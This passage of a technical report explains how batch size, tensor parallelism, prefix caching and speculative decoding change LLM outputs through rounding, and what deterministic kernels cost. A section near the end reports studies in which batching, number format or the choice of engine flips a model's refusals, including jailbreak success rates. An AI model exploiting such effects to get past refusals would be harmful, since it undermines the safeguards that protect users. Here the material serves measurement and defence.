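A service can change its arithmetic without changing its chips. The JRC study treats a new batch size or vectorised computation as harmless if the results stay identical. On real chips, most of the changes in this section alter a model's predictions, usually because they change the order in which a kernel adds numbers, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic. The main exception is placing whole layers on different chips.

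### Why the number of requests matters

When an engine processes several requests together, it stacks their numbers as the rows of a matrix X and multiplies X by the weights W. The result for row i and column j is

yᵢⱼ = Σₖ xᵢₖ wₖⱼ.

Only row i of X appears in this sum, so the other requests contribute no terms to it. But a kernel can add the terms in many orders, and the fastest order depends on how many rows X has.

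An A100 has 108 processor blocks, or cores, and a kernel is fast only if it keeps most of them busy. With many rows, it can do this by giving each core whole sums to compute. When there are too few rows for that, it splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial totals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

Thinking Machines describe three operations in which this can happen. The simplest is normalisation, which rescales each row. The common version, RMSNorm, divides a row by the square root of the average of its squared values, so it needs a sum over the whole row. With 200 rows, every core has at least one row and no sum needs splitting. With 2,000 rows, each core processes more rows one after another, and each sum is still computed the same way. With four rows, assigning one core to each row would leave more than a hundred cores idle, so a fast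 kernel splits each row among several cores.

In matrix multiplication, the kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a core. A 1,024 by 1,024 output contains only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, which would leave 44 of the A100's 108 cores idle. To use them, the kernel can split each sum in a tile among several cores, a method called split-K. Alternatively, it can use smaller tiles, which need a different matrix instruction that may add the products in another order. For a single row, the fastest kernels usually don't use the matrix units at all.

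Attention computes sums over the earlier tokens. During generation, each request normally adds one new token per forward pass, but that token may draw on thousands of earlier ones, so kernels often split the earlier tokens among cores. If it takes four splits to fill the chip, 1,000 earlier tokens are divided into groups of 250, one per core. In a larger batch, the other requests keep more cores busy, so the kernel might use only two splits of 500.

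A request's position in the batch usually doesn't affect its output. *LLM-42* lists NVIDIA's cuBLAS multiplication and the default normalisation kernels in two popular engines as sensitive to batch size but not to position. Stream-K is an exception, a matrix multiplication method that splits the sums differently for different tiles.

How much batch size changes a result depends heavily on the values being multiplied. When the Thinking Machines script multiplied one row alone and then in a batch of 2,048, the results differed by as much as 1,669. Rounding errors were unusually large in this test because the inputs ranged from −1,000 to 1,000 and produced partial sums of around a billion that almost cancelled.

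### Why a busy server looks random

Thinking Machines argue that outputs mostly don't vary because of the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel threads finish, though this is a common explanation. The finishing order affects the order in which numbers are added only if a kernel adds each partial result to the total as soon as it arrives, using an instruction called an atomic add, and a typical forward pass contains no atomic adds. Many kernels keep each sum on one core, and those that split sums can combine the parts in a fixed order.

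The load on the server varies, and it determines the batch size and therefore how the kernels add numbers. Users can't see the other requests in a batch, so the effect of those requests looks random to them. Servers that run on CPUs or TPUs have the same problem.

The 1,000 greedy responses about Richard Feynman were identical until the 103rd token, just after his date of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Most of the 80 distinct responses diverged later, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

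The correct explanation is more encouraging for anyone judging a change, because engineers can control the batch size but not the timing of threads.

A new batch-size setting usually changes the mix of batch sizes a server runs. A server with a maximum batch size of 32 already runs batches of many sizes, and raising the maximum to 64 adds larger batches and changes how often each size occurs.

### Batch sizes that give equal results

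Cankaya kept one request fixed and varied the other requests in its batch. The fixed request's results never changed with the content of the other requests, but they usually changed with the number of requests. The exceptions depended on the length of the text and on whether the model was reading a prompt or generating text.

When a model reads a prompt, every token is a row of the matrix, so the number of rows is the batch size times the prompt length. A long prompt can therefore fill the chip on its own. Cankaya found that batch size did not affect the results for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. For somewhat shorter prompts, only the larger batch sizes gave the same results as each other.

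During generation, each request contributes one row to the matrix. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, still gave identical results, because kernels are optimised for certain matrix sizes and may process both batches the same way. At any given text length, the same batch sizes matched each other for every prompt. Matches became rarer as the text grew, probably because a longer text gives the attention kernel more ways to split its sums.

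A service that reads long documents and replies with a single token could therefore be unaffected by batch size, because the first output token comes from the pass that reads the prompt. Batch size could still affect a service that writes long replies. The 4,000-token threshold comes from Cankaya's models, chips and software, so an engineer should check it on their own system before relying on it.

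### Kernels that really are random

A few kernels do use atomic adds. Cankaya found them only in kernels that convert integer-quantised weights back for multiplication. An AWQ version of Qwen3-8B gave the same bits on every run, as did a GPTQ version when vLLM used the Marlin kernel. When Cankaya switched Marlin off, vLLM fell back on the ExLlama kernel, and repeated runs gave different log probabilities.

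Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large model with 4-bit integer weights, also gave different results between runs. Several other mixture-of-experts models gave identical log probabilities on repeated runs with about 120,000 tokens of text, so size and architecture did not cause the variation.

A deployment that uses one of these kernels can't reliably reproduce its own outputs bit for bit. The GPTQ example shows that the weights file may not be the cause, so an engineer should check which kernel the engine selected before attributing the differences to the quantisation method.

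### Vectorised instructions

Using a vector instruction for several separate additions or multiplications normally changes nothing, because IEEE 754 fixes the result of each. Summing a list can give a different result, because a processor that handles eight numbers at a time can keep eight running totals and combine them at the end instead of adding from left to right. The vector version of a function such as the exponential may also use a different approximation.

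Thinking Machines note that some CPU kernels use vector instructions for part of an array and ordinary instructions for the rest. If the vector instruction takes eight numbers and the array has 19, the last three go through the ordinary instruction. If another request makes the array longer, those three may go through the vector instruction instead and come out slightly different. Vectorised computation is therefore not always exact in practice, though it is in theory. There don't seem to be any published measurements of how much this affects a language model's outputs.

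### Splitting each layer across chips

A model that is too large for one chip, or too slow on one, can run on several. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds part of every layer's weight matrices. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains why splitting the matrices this way changes the results.

There are two ways to divide a weight matrix. If each chip gets some of the columns, it computes complete sums for those columns, and the engine puts the results side by side. This doesn't require a new order of addition. If each chip gets some of the rows, it can compute only part of every sum, and the chips have to add their partial results:

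XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C,

where C is the number of chips. With eight products, one chip might add p₁ to p₈ from left to right. Two chips compute (p₁ + … + p₄) + (p₅ + … + p₈), and four chips add four pairs.

Engines use both methods because the output of a column split is already divided in the way a row split requires. In the models Zhang and colleagues describe, the attention block and the feed-forward block in each layer both end with a row split. A 36-layer model of this kind therefore has 72 multiplications in which the number of chips affects the order of addition.

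Zhang and colleagues ran four models on 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs with batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They used random sampling with fixed seeds, so the responses would have been identical in exact arithmetic. The table shows the average number of different responses to each problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

| Model | Configurations | Different responses, ordinary kernels | Different responses, batch-invariant kernels |
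|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 12.00 | 7.87 |
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 12.00 | 7.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 9.60 | 7.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 9.00 | 6.90 |

(Qwen3-32B was too big for one of these GPUs, so it has only nine configurations.)

With ordinary kernels, three of the four models gave a different response in every configuration. The responses were long, up to 8,192 tokens for the Qwen models and 2,048 for the others, so small differences had many chances to change a token.

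Batch-invariant kernels stopped batch size from affecting the response on one or two GPUs, but not on four or eight. This allows up to eight different responses in total (one on one GPU, one on two, and up to three each on four and eight), which is close to the measured averages.

The likely reason is the step that adds the chips' partial results. Two numbers have the same sum in either order, so the order of addition can't matter with two GPUs, but it can with four or more. *LLM-42* notes that the classic method, which passes partial results around a ring of chips, adds them in an order that depends on a token's position in the batch.

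### Copying the model or dividing it by layers

An operator can put a complete copy of the model on every chip and divide the requests among the copies, instead of dividing each layer. Engineers call this data parallelism. It doesn't introduce any sums across chips, but each copy receives fewer requests, so it has the same effect as changing the batch size.

In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds some of the layers in full and passes its results to the next chip. In theory this doesn't change the outputs, and it doesn't seem to in practice, because moving numbers between chips doesn't round them. Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 on one, two and four A100s and found no change in the outputs. However, an engine may split a batch into smaller ones to keep all the chips busy. This would change the batch size, so an engineer should check whether the engine does this before assuming the outputs will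 match.

### Reusing cached text

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a system prompt or the earlier turns of a conversation. With prefix caching, the engine keeps its attention cache between requests and computes only the new part of the prompt. In exact arithmetic this doesn't change the output, because the stored results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it.

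When part of a prompt is cached, the engine processes fewer rows than it would for the whole prompt, so its kernels may add numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines give the example of an attention kernel that processes text in blocks of 32 tokens. A 128-token prompt takes four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are cached and the kernel handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, so the sum has five parts instead of four. Reading a long prompt in several chunks can cause the same problem.

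*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect of prefix caching on 80 tasks in which a model calls software tools over several turns. The researchers used greedy decoding and sent one request at a time so that other requests could not interfere. Without prefix caching, repeated runs matched in all ten configurations, down to the log probability of every token. With caching on, 36% to 91% of the tasks diverged from the uncached run.

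A task counted as different if any of its roughly ten requests differed, so the share of individual requests that differed was lower. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that prefix caching in vLLM changed the text for 30% to 52% of prompts.

Cached runs also differed from each other, because the results depended on what the server had stored. One of the two engines tested, llama.cpp, keeps a second cache of whole conversations by default. In one configuration, two cached runs differed on 31 of 80 tasks with this second cache on and on one task with it off. The task that still differed was the first, which began with an empty cache in one run but not in the other. When the researchers restored the cache to the same state each time, the results repeated exactly. As with batch size, the server was deterministic, but its output depended on something the user couldn't see.

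Quantisation made outputs in llama.cpp more sensitive to prefix caching. For Qwen2.5-7B, prefix caching changed the output on 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. When the researchers converted the 4-bit weights back to 16-bit numbers and ran them through the 16-bit kernels, the share was no longer detectably different from the 16-bit model's. Most of the increase therefore came from the quantised kernels rather than the rounded weights. Quantising a model can thus make its outputs less repeatable, and an engineer who tests each version only once would miss this.

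Even the ordinary attention cache, which an engine uses within a single response, can change the output. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) found that FP16 models consistently gave different outputs with and without it. Nearly every service uses this cache, so the difference matters mainly when an engineer compares a service with a simple reference program that recomputes everything.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

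Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small model, or a simple rule such as copying from earlier text, draft the next few tokens. The main model then checks all of them in one forward pass. Under greedy decoding, the engine keeps the drafted tokens until one differs from the main model's most probable token, which it uses instead. In exact arithmetic, this produces the same text as decoding without drafting.

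When sampling randomly, the engine keeps a drafted token with probability p/q, where p is the token's probability under the main model and q is its probability under the draft model. If p is larger than q, the engine always keeps the token. In the earlier example, the main model gives "all" 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Suppose the draft model gives "all" 0.60 and "the" 0.40. It drafts "all" 60% of the time, and the engine keeps it with probability 0.44/0.60, so "all" comes out 44% of the time. In the same way, "the" comes out 33% of the time.

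The engine rejects the draft in the other 23% of cases and chooses between "your" and "that" in the ratio 15 to 8, so these words also get their correct probabilities. In theory, this leaves the output distribution exactly the same (level 3 with a tolerance of zero). A particular response can still differ, even with the same random seed, because the engine uses its random numbers differently.

The pass that checks drafted tokens processes several rows at once, while ordinary decoding processes one. Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, tested whether this changes responses, using a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, one request at a time, with greedy decoding and responses of up to 128 tokens. Checking four drafted tokens per pass changed 90 of 150 responses. Running ordinary decoding twice changed none of 60.

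They also compared the logits from passes of different widths (the number of tokens computed in one pass). Widths 2 and 3 gave identical bits, and so did widths 4, 5 and 6. Width 1 matched none of the wider passes they tried, up to 32. When they used a width of 5 for every pass after the prompt, filling unused rows with dummy tokens, decoding with and without drafts gave the same text for all 100 prompts. This is good evidence that the drafting procedure was correct and that the changing widths caused the differences.

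The rounding differences also stay in the attention cache. Khan and Kumar R compared three kinds of pass with ordinary decoding at 5,253 positions. The top token differed at 40 positions when a wide pass read an ordinary cache, at 42 when a single-token pass read a cache written by wide passes, and at 37 when a wide pass read a cache written by wide passes. Returning to single-token passes therefore doesn't restore the original results while the cache entries written by wide passes remain. Switching off speculative decoding partway through a response would have the same limitation.

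Other studies also found differences, though the size varied:

- Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026), in *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, tested a model that drafts its own tokens on 1,190 prompts. In BF16, only 45% of the responses matched ordinary decoding exactly.
- *FACT* (2026) compared single predictions after the same preceding text. In BF16, 128 of 12,800 differed. A separate test in FP32 found no differences at 52,224 positions, which suggests that the BF16 differences came from rounding.
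- *Batch Speculative Decoding Done Right* (2025) reached 95% agreement with ordinary decoding after fixing faults in how software handles several requests at once.

The figures for whole responses aren't directly comparable because they depend on the length of the text. In Khan and Kumar R's test, 32% of responses had changed by the 64th token and 60% by the 128th.

Differences in the output of batched speculative decoding can come from bugs as well as rounding. Requests in a batch accept different numbers of drafted tokens, so the engine must track a separate position for each request, and mistakes in this tracking can corrupt the text. The checking pass must also use the main model's exact weights. *SpecPilot* (2026) notes that a checking pass at lower precision can change tokens even when the model clearly prefers one, whereas a different order of addition should matter only when the top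 two tokens are almost tied. vLLM's documentation page *Speculative Decoding* also warns that precision and batch size can make outputs with drafting differ from outputs without it.

Prefix caching and speculative decoding both make it harder to reproduce an old output. Cankaya recommends recording the chip, weights, parallelism, software versions and the batch size at every forward pass. Engineers who use these techniques should also record how many tokens came from the cache and how many drafted tokens each pass checked. Even that may not be enough if nobody knows which earlier passes filled the cache, because its entries contain the rounding errors of those passes.

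## How rounding differences become different answers

Most rounding differences don't change the text a user sees. Adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits of nearly every logit, but greedy decoding still picks the same token at almost every step. The text changes only where the model's two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied.

### Near-ties

Let g be the gap between the two highest logits, and let δ be the change in that gap caused by a new batch size or chip. The top token changes if g + δ is below zero, which requires δ to be negative and larger in size than g. The softmax makes the leading token eᵍ times as likely as the runner-up. With a gap of 2, it is about seven times as likely, and a shift of a few hundredths doesn't change the top token. With a gap of 0.05, it is only about 5% more likely, and a shift of −0.06 puts the runner-up first.

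Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters in FP16 on the same texts, first one at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, and at all 62 the gap between the top two tokens was below 0.05. Only 4.3% of positions had a gap that small, and about 96% of those kept their top token. Running each text alone a second time changed nothing.

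They also compared three number formats on one GPU:

| Format | Typical change in the gap | Smallest non-zero change | Top tokens that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.084 | 0.0625 | 320 |
| FP16 | 0.011 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| FP32 | 0.000012 | 0.000001 | 0 |

In each format, the smallest possible change to a number is one step to its neighbour. BF16's steps are eight times as wide as FP16's, and about seven times as many top tokens changed with BF16 as with FP16.

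The earlier example from Yuan and colleagues, in which one run chose "know" and another chose "have", is consistent with this explanation. In one run the two words had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91%, which corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.125. In the other run the gap was almost zero. BF16 values between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step was enough to change the word.

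Exact ties between the two leading tokens are common in BF16. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) recorded log probabilities for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. In 38% of responses, the two leading tokens had the same BF16 value in at least one position.

### One changed token and a long answer

After the first changed token, the two runs continue from different texts, so they can diverge further even without more rounding differences. In one of Rane's tests, the model gave the correct answer to a school maths problem, 26, in all three runs of the original setup. With prefix caching on, the first 46% of the response's characters were the same. The response then included one extra word in a sentence restating part of the problem, and the calculation that followed gave 13.

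Longer answers have more chances to change. If each token has the same chance p of changing, an answer of n tokens stays the same with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a chance of 1 in 10,000 per token, this gives:

| Length of answer (tokens) | Answers with no change |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

Measured rates can be much higher than 1 in 10,000. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found that batching changed 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens in five BF16 models on maths and coding problems. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, was 0.48%. At that rate, by the formula, half of all answers would change by about the 144th token, and fewer than 1% of 1,000-token answers would stay the same.

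When the formula uses an average rate, it underestimates how many answers stay the same, because some answers contain many near-ties and others contain almost none.

It is less clear whether the rounding errors themselves grow as an answer gets longer. Yuan and colleagues write that the errors accumulate during generation. But Chu and colleagues found that the disturbance in the attention cache stayed flat until a token changed, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that a token's position in the text changed the disturbance's size by only about 5%. Long answers therefore probably diverge mainly because they pass through more near-ties.

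### Yuan and colleagues' experiment

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, one for each combination of two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They repeated everything in BF16, FP16 and FP32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and the other two were ordinary chat models with a limit of 2,048.

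The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on MATH500 and on the 30 competition problems of AIME'24:

| Model and benchmark | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning), AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning), AIME'24 | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (chat), AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
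| Llama 3.1 8B (chat), AIME'24 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning), MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning), MATH500 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (chat), MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (chat), MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Answer length varied even more. On AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation of answer length for a given question averaged about 9,200 tokens for the Qwen reasoning model and 9,300 for the Llama reasoning model, compared with 211 and 119 for the two chat models. In FP32 it was zero for all four.

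Yuan and colleagues also counted the questions on which at least two of the 12 responses differed. For the Qwen reasoning model on MATH500, they found differences on 99.6% of questions in BF16, 86% in FP16 and 5.8% in FP32. (One passage in the paper gives 2.2% for FP32, which doesn't match the full table.) The first difference came after an average of 65 tokens in BF16, 395 in FP16 and 1,826 in FP32.

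FP32 therefore delays and reduces divergence but doesn't prevent it. On the hardest set of coding problems, 24% of one reasoning model's responses and 30% of the other's still diverged. FP32 also roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, partly avoids these increases.

GPU count, GPU type and batch size each affected the probabilities of the leading tokens but had no consistent effect on accuracy. A changed token often replaces a word such as "the" with "that" without changing the final answer.

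### What the 9% figure shows

The accuracy variation of up to 9% in the paper's abstract is a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, given in the top left cell of the table, for one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 30 questions. It is not a 9% loss or a typical result. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation is a little under three questions. In the six A100 configurations, the model got between 11 and 16 questions right in BF16 and 13 every time in FP32.

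Chance would produce a spread of about this size if each configuration gave the model a fresh attempt at the test. If the model had a 50% chance of getting each of the 30 questions right, independently in every configuration, the standard deviation of its score would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 points. The result is good evidence that rounding changed many answers on AIME'24, but very weak evidence that any configuration makes the model better at maths. On the 500 questions of MATH500, the same model's spread was only about one point.

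### Different text and different ability

A better test for a change in ability is to sample many answers to each question and average the scores. Rounding changes each token's probability only slightly, so under random sampling the average should hardly change.

Yuan and colleagues' sampling results mostly support this. They used a temperature of 0.7 and six configurations of A100s, with 64 runs of AIME'24 and four of MATH500. These are the average scores over the six configurations for the two reasoning models:

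| Model and benchmark | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | 54.9% | 54.5% | 54.4% |
| Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 90.7% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| Llama-8B, AIME'24 | 42.7% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| Llama-8B, MATH500 | 84.8% | 84.1% | 83.8% |

For the Llama model, BF16 had the lowest score on one benchmark and the highest on the other, so it was not consistently better or worse. Averaging over more runs also reduced the spread between configurations. For the Qwen model on AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation between configurations was 9.15 points under greedy decoding, 1.7 with 16 runs and 0.4 with 64. With 64 runs, FP32 had a larger spread, 0.7 points. Yuan and colleagues say that averaged scores can still vary significantly between systems, but that claim fits their 16-run results much better than their 64-run results.

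A repeatable score isn't necessarily representative. With greedy decoding in FP32, the Qwen model scored 43.3% on AIME'24 in all six A100 configurations, about 11 points below its sampled average. Greedy decoding may suit this model less well, but one set of 30 answers is too small to establish that, and reproducing the same answers adds no evidence.

Rane measured changes in wording separately from changes in correctness, using greedy decoding on 3,380 questions from five benchmarks. Submitting the same questions in a different order changed the text of 29% of the responses, but only 1.7% of the answers switched between right and wrong, and accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point.

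Rane then made seven changes that would have no effect in exact arithmetic, including prefix caching, a smaller maximum batch and three kinds of speculative decoding. Each changed 28% to 31% of the texts and switched 1.5% to 1.8% of the answers between right and wrong, about as many as reordering did. With batch-invariant kernels, none of the seven changed any tokens. Storing the attention cache in FP8 still switched 3.9% of answers with those kernels, as expected, because it rounds the stored numbers themselves.

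Most of the switched answers were long. On MATH500, where responses could run to 4,096 tokens, the seven changes switched 4.5% to 6.5% of answers, but they switched at most 0.4% on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Response length predicted a switch almost as well as the model's small margins did. Rane tested only one model on one consumer GPU, so the rates may not apply to other services.

### Diffusion language models

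A stable average can hide changed answers in other kinds of model too. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, studied diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in the tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They tested two versions of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, in BF16, FP16 and 8-bit integers on A100 and H100 GPUs. They also varied settings of the diffusion process, such as the number of steps.

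Scores on multiple-choice benchmarks hardly changed. On PIQA, the original LLaDA averaged 73.5% across the three number formats, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. But individual answers did change. On a question about the average acceleration of two cyclists, the correct option was D, but the 8-bit version chose A and the BF16 and FP16 versions chose C. All three were wrong, so the benchmark score was the same. In all three such examples in the paper, the two 16-bit formats agree and only the 8-bit version differs, so they illustrate the effect of quantisation better than that of small rounding differences.

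The paper's main statistic is weaker evidence than it appears. Fang and colleagues report "sample-level" standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 and interpret them as large changes in individual answers. But they calculate each standard deviation across questions in one fixed configuration. If a model gets a share p of questions right, the result will be close to √(p(1 − p)), even if no answer changes. For p = 0.735, this formula gives 0.44, and the paper reports 0.438.

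An appendix on ordinary language models shows the problem. Llama 2 scored 78.24% on PIQA at every temperature, but the sample-level figure was still 0.413, exactly what the formula gives. The better evidence is the paper's separate count of how often the predicted option changed when Fang and colleagues varied the diffusion settings or the number of random samples processed together.

Coding scores were less stable. The original LLaDA's HumanEval scores on A100s and H100s had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. With only two scores, that means they differed by five of the 164 problems.

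### Refusals and other safety behaviour

When a model is almost evenly split between refusing a request and answering it, a rounding difference could change which it does. Kadadekar (2026) ran the largest test of this in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, giving models the same prompts in different batch sizes with greedy decoding. The prompts included harmful requests, attempts to talk the model out of refusing, and ordinary knowledge questions for comparison.

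In a first experiment on three small models, automatic scoring found that batching changed the answers in 0.51% of the safety comparisons and 0.14% of the ordinary ones. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Many of the rest were refusals in different words, which the scoring software had misread. The corrected safety rate was about 0.16%, or one in 600, which is not clearly above the rate for ordinary questions.

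A second experiment with 15 models found no general tendency for safety behaviour to change more than other behaviour. Safety behaviour changed at rates from zero to 2.39%, depending on the model. In total, 81 refusals became answers and 159 answers became refusals. The kind of safety training a model had received did not predict how often its safety behaviour changed. The share of all its outputs that changed with batch size did, with a correlation of 0.91. An engineer can therefore get an early warning from ordinary prompts, without needing harmful ones.

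Kadadekar also tested whether the content of the other requests in a batch matters and found no overall effect. This agrees with Cankaya's finding that only the number of other requests changed a result. But the experiment could have missed any effect smaller than 4.7 percentage points, and Kadadekar could confirm for only 22% of cases that the requests had run together. Of the 31 responses that did change between safe and unsafe, 28 became less safe, but 31 cases are too few to base a policy on.

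To check the cause, Kadadekar used an H100 to rerun 55 prompts whose scores had changed in the first experiment. The scores of 22 changed again with standard kernels, but none changed with batch-invariant kernels. This strongly suggests that the order of addition caused the changes in these models, which had 1 to 3 billion parameters. It doesn't show how often refusals change in much larger models.

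Some safety systems use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations rather than its text, for instance to detect a harmful request. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found, as an earlier study had, that batch size had little effect on the activations on the prompt. A probe that reads only the prompt should therefore be less affected by batching than a decision that depends on a long generated answer.

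Changing the inference engine can have a larger effect. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran two models in six engines on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Llama 3.1 8B resisted consistently in all six. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the share of successful attacks differed by 8.9 percentage points between the best and worst engines. Engines can differ in much more than rounding, including how they format prompts, so this result can't be attributed to batch size or number format.

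There is less evidence on the effect of number format alone. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a model can refuse a request in BF16 and answer it in FP16, or the reverse, but it demonstrates this only for inputs that the researchers deliberately searched for. Its success rates measure how often such a search works, not how often switching formats would change whether a model refuses in ordinary use.

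## Making outputs bit-identical, and what it costs

Engineers can prevent rounding differences by making the software add numbers in the same order even when conditions such as the batch size, the number of chips or the type of chip change. Different methods cover different conditions, and most slow the service down. Switching one on makes outputs repeatable under the conditions it covers, but some won't match what the service returned before, because the method may fix a different order of addition from the one used earlier.

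### One order of addition for every batch size

An ordinary kernel picks an order of addition that suits the size of the batch. A batch-invariant kernel uses the same order for a request no matter how many others are in the batch. Thinking Machines developed such kernels for the three operations where the order matters:

- In normalisation, each row always stays on one core. A small batch leaves most cores idle, but it also finishes quickly. The alternative is to split every row in the same way at every batch size, which suits small batches and wastes some work on large ones.
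- In matrix multiplication, each core completes every sum in its own tile. The kernel never divides a sum among cores, even when some of them have nothing to do.
- In attention, the kernel can avoid splitting the earlier tokens among cores, or split them in a way that doesn't depend on the other requests.

The two main open-source inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, now have a mode of this kind. According to *LLM-42*, they use either the Thinking Machines kernels or their own. In an independent test of vLLM's mode in *BlockLock*, changing the other requests did not alter a request's output text or its 20 highest logits in any of the 80 test conditions. The guarantee holds only while the chip type, software version and number of chips stay the same.

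These modes apply to the whole server, so if one customer needs repeatable output, every request in the batch has to use the slower kernels.

### Why the reported costs disagree

Published figures for the slowdown from batch invariance range from about 10% to several hundred per cent. Some are losses of throughput and others are increases in time, so similar percentages can mean different slowdowns. For example, a 52% loss of throughput means that the same work takes 1/0.48, or about 2.1, times as long. The last column below converts every figure to a multiple of the original time.

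| What was measured | Reported cost | Time for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication alone, figure quoted by Cooper and colleagues | about 20% slower | about 1.2 times |
| One matrix multiplication from Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, *LLM-42* | 63% less throughput | 2.7 times |
| SGLang, Qwen3-8B on four GPUs, batches of 64, Zhang and colleagues | 10–33% more time | 1.1 to 1.3 times |
| SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B, 4,096 requests, *LLM-42* | 24–36% less throughput | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
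| SGLang, Llama 3 models on H100s, quoted by Gu and colleagues | up to 52% less throughput | up to 2.1 times |
| vLLM, Qwen3-8B and 14B, batches of four, *BlockLock* | 118–150% more time | 2.2 to 2.5 times |

The 20% figure covers a single operation and comes from Thinking Machines' own kernels. It isn't safe to rely on even for that operation. In the second row, the same batch-invariant kernels reached 194 trillion operations per second, while NVIDIA's cuBLAS library reached 527 trillion. NVIDIA's kernels could split sums among cores and used newer features of the H100, while the batch-invariant ones did neither.

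The 52% figure comes from a later version of *LLM-42* than the 24–36% range and is a maximum for a whole server, so it doesn't contradict the 20% figure.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the largest loss in *CORUN*. They tested vLLM 0.25.0 on three large models and found that its batch-invariant mode cut throughput by up to 74%. The time for one generation step with 32 requests rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Matrix multiplication, measured on its own, was up to 36 times slower. The gap was widest when the sums were long and the output had few columns, because an ordinary kernel splits each sum in that case to keep the chip busy.

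A live service can slow down more than these figures indicate, because requests queue when the server falls behind. *LLM-42* tested SGLang at 12 requests per second and found a median response time of 4.64 seconds in deterministic mode and 2.15 seconds in ordinary mode. At 18 requests per second, the medians were 10.6 and 2.84 seconds.

DeepSeek-V4 also runs deterministically, to help with debugging and reproducible training, but Zhao and colleagues don't report the overhead. A claim of "minimal overhead" can't be compared with the table unless it comes with a workload and an ordinary version as a baseline. It could still be true of kernels that a developer has tuned for one model on one type of chip, unlike the Thinking Machines kernels, which had no such tuning.

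### Keeping the batch the same shape

Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result in any position in a batch, as long as the batch keeps its size. A server can therefore keep its fast kernels and control the size of the batch instead. Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, does this in four steps:

1. It reads each prompt alone, so the other requests can't affect the shape of the computation.
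2. During generation, it always computes a batch of 256, with dummy entries in the unused places.
3. It stops the attention kernel from splitting the earlier tokens during generation, and adds partial results from different chips in a fixed order.
4. It ties the random numbers for sampling to each request, not to the request's place in the batch.

Zhao and colleagues prove that these steps give the same text regardless of what other requests arrive or when. The proof assumes the same hardware, software and number of chips, and that the kernels don't depend on position. In a small experiment, they ran 32 prompts on each of three models, alone and then together, with random sampling, and compared at most eight output tokens per prompt. All the compared tokens matched, but eight tokens is very short, so confidence in the result has to rest mostly on the proof and on earlier tests of the kernels.

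The same generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It works best when the server is full. With only one active request, it was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the padded batch was larger than 64. CoRun also reads prompts one at a time, which makes users wait. In one test, it spent the first 30 seconds reading prompts and generated nothing beyond first tokens. CoRun therefore suits a laboratory running a large evaluation better than a chat service.

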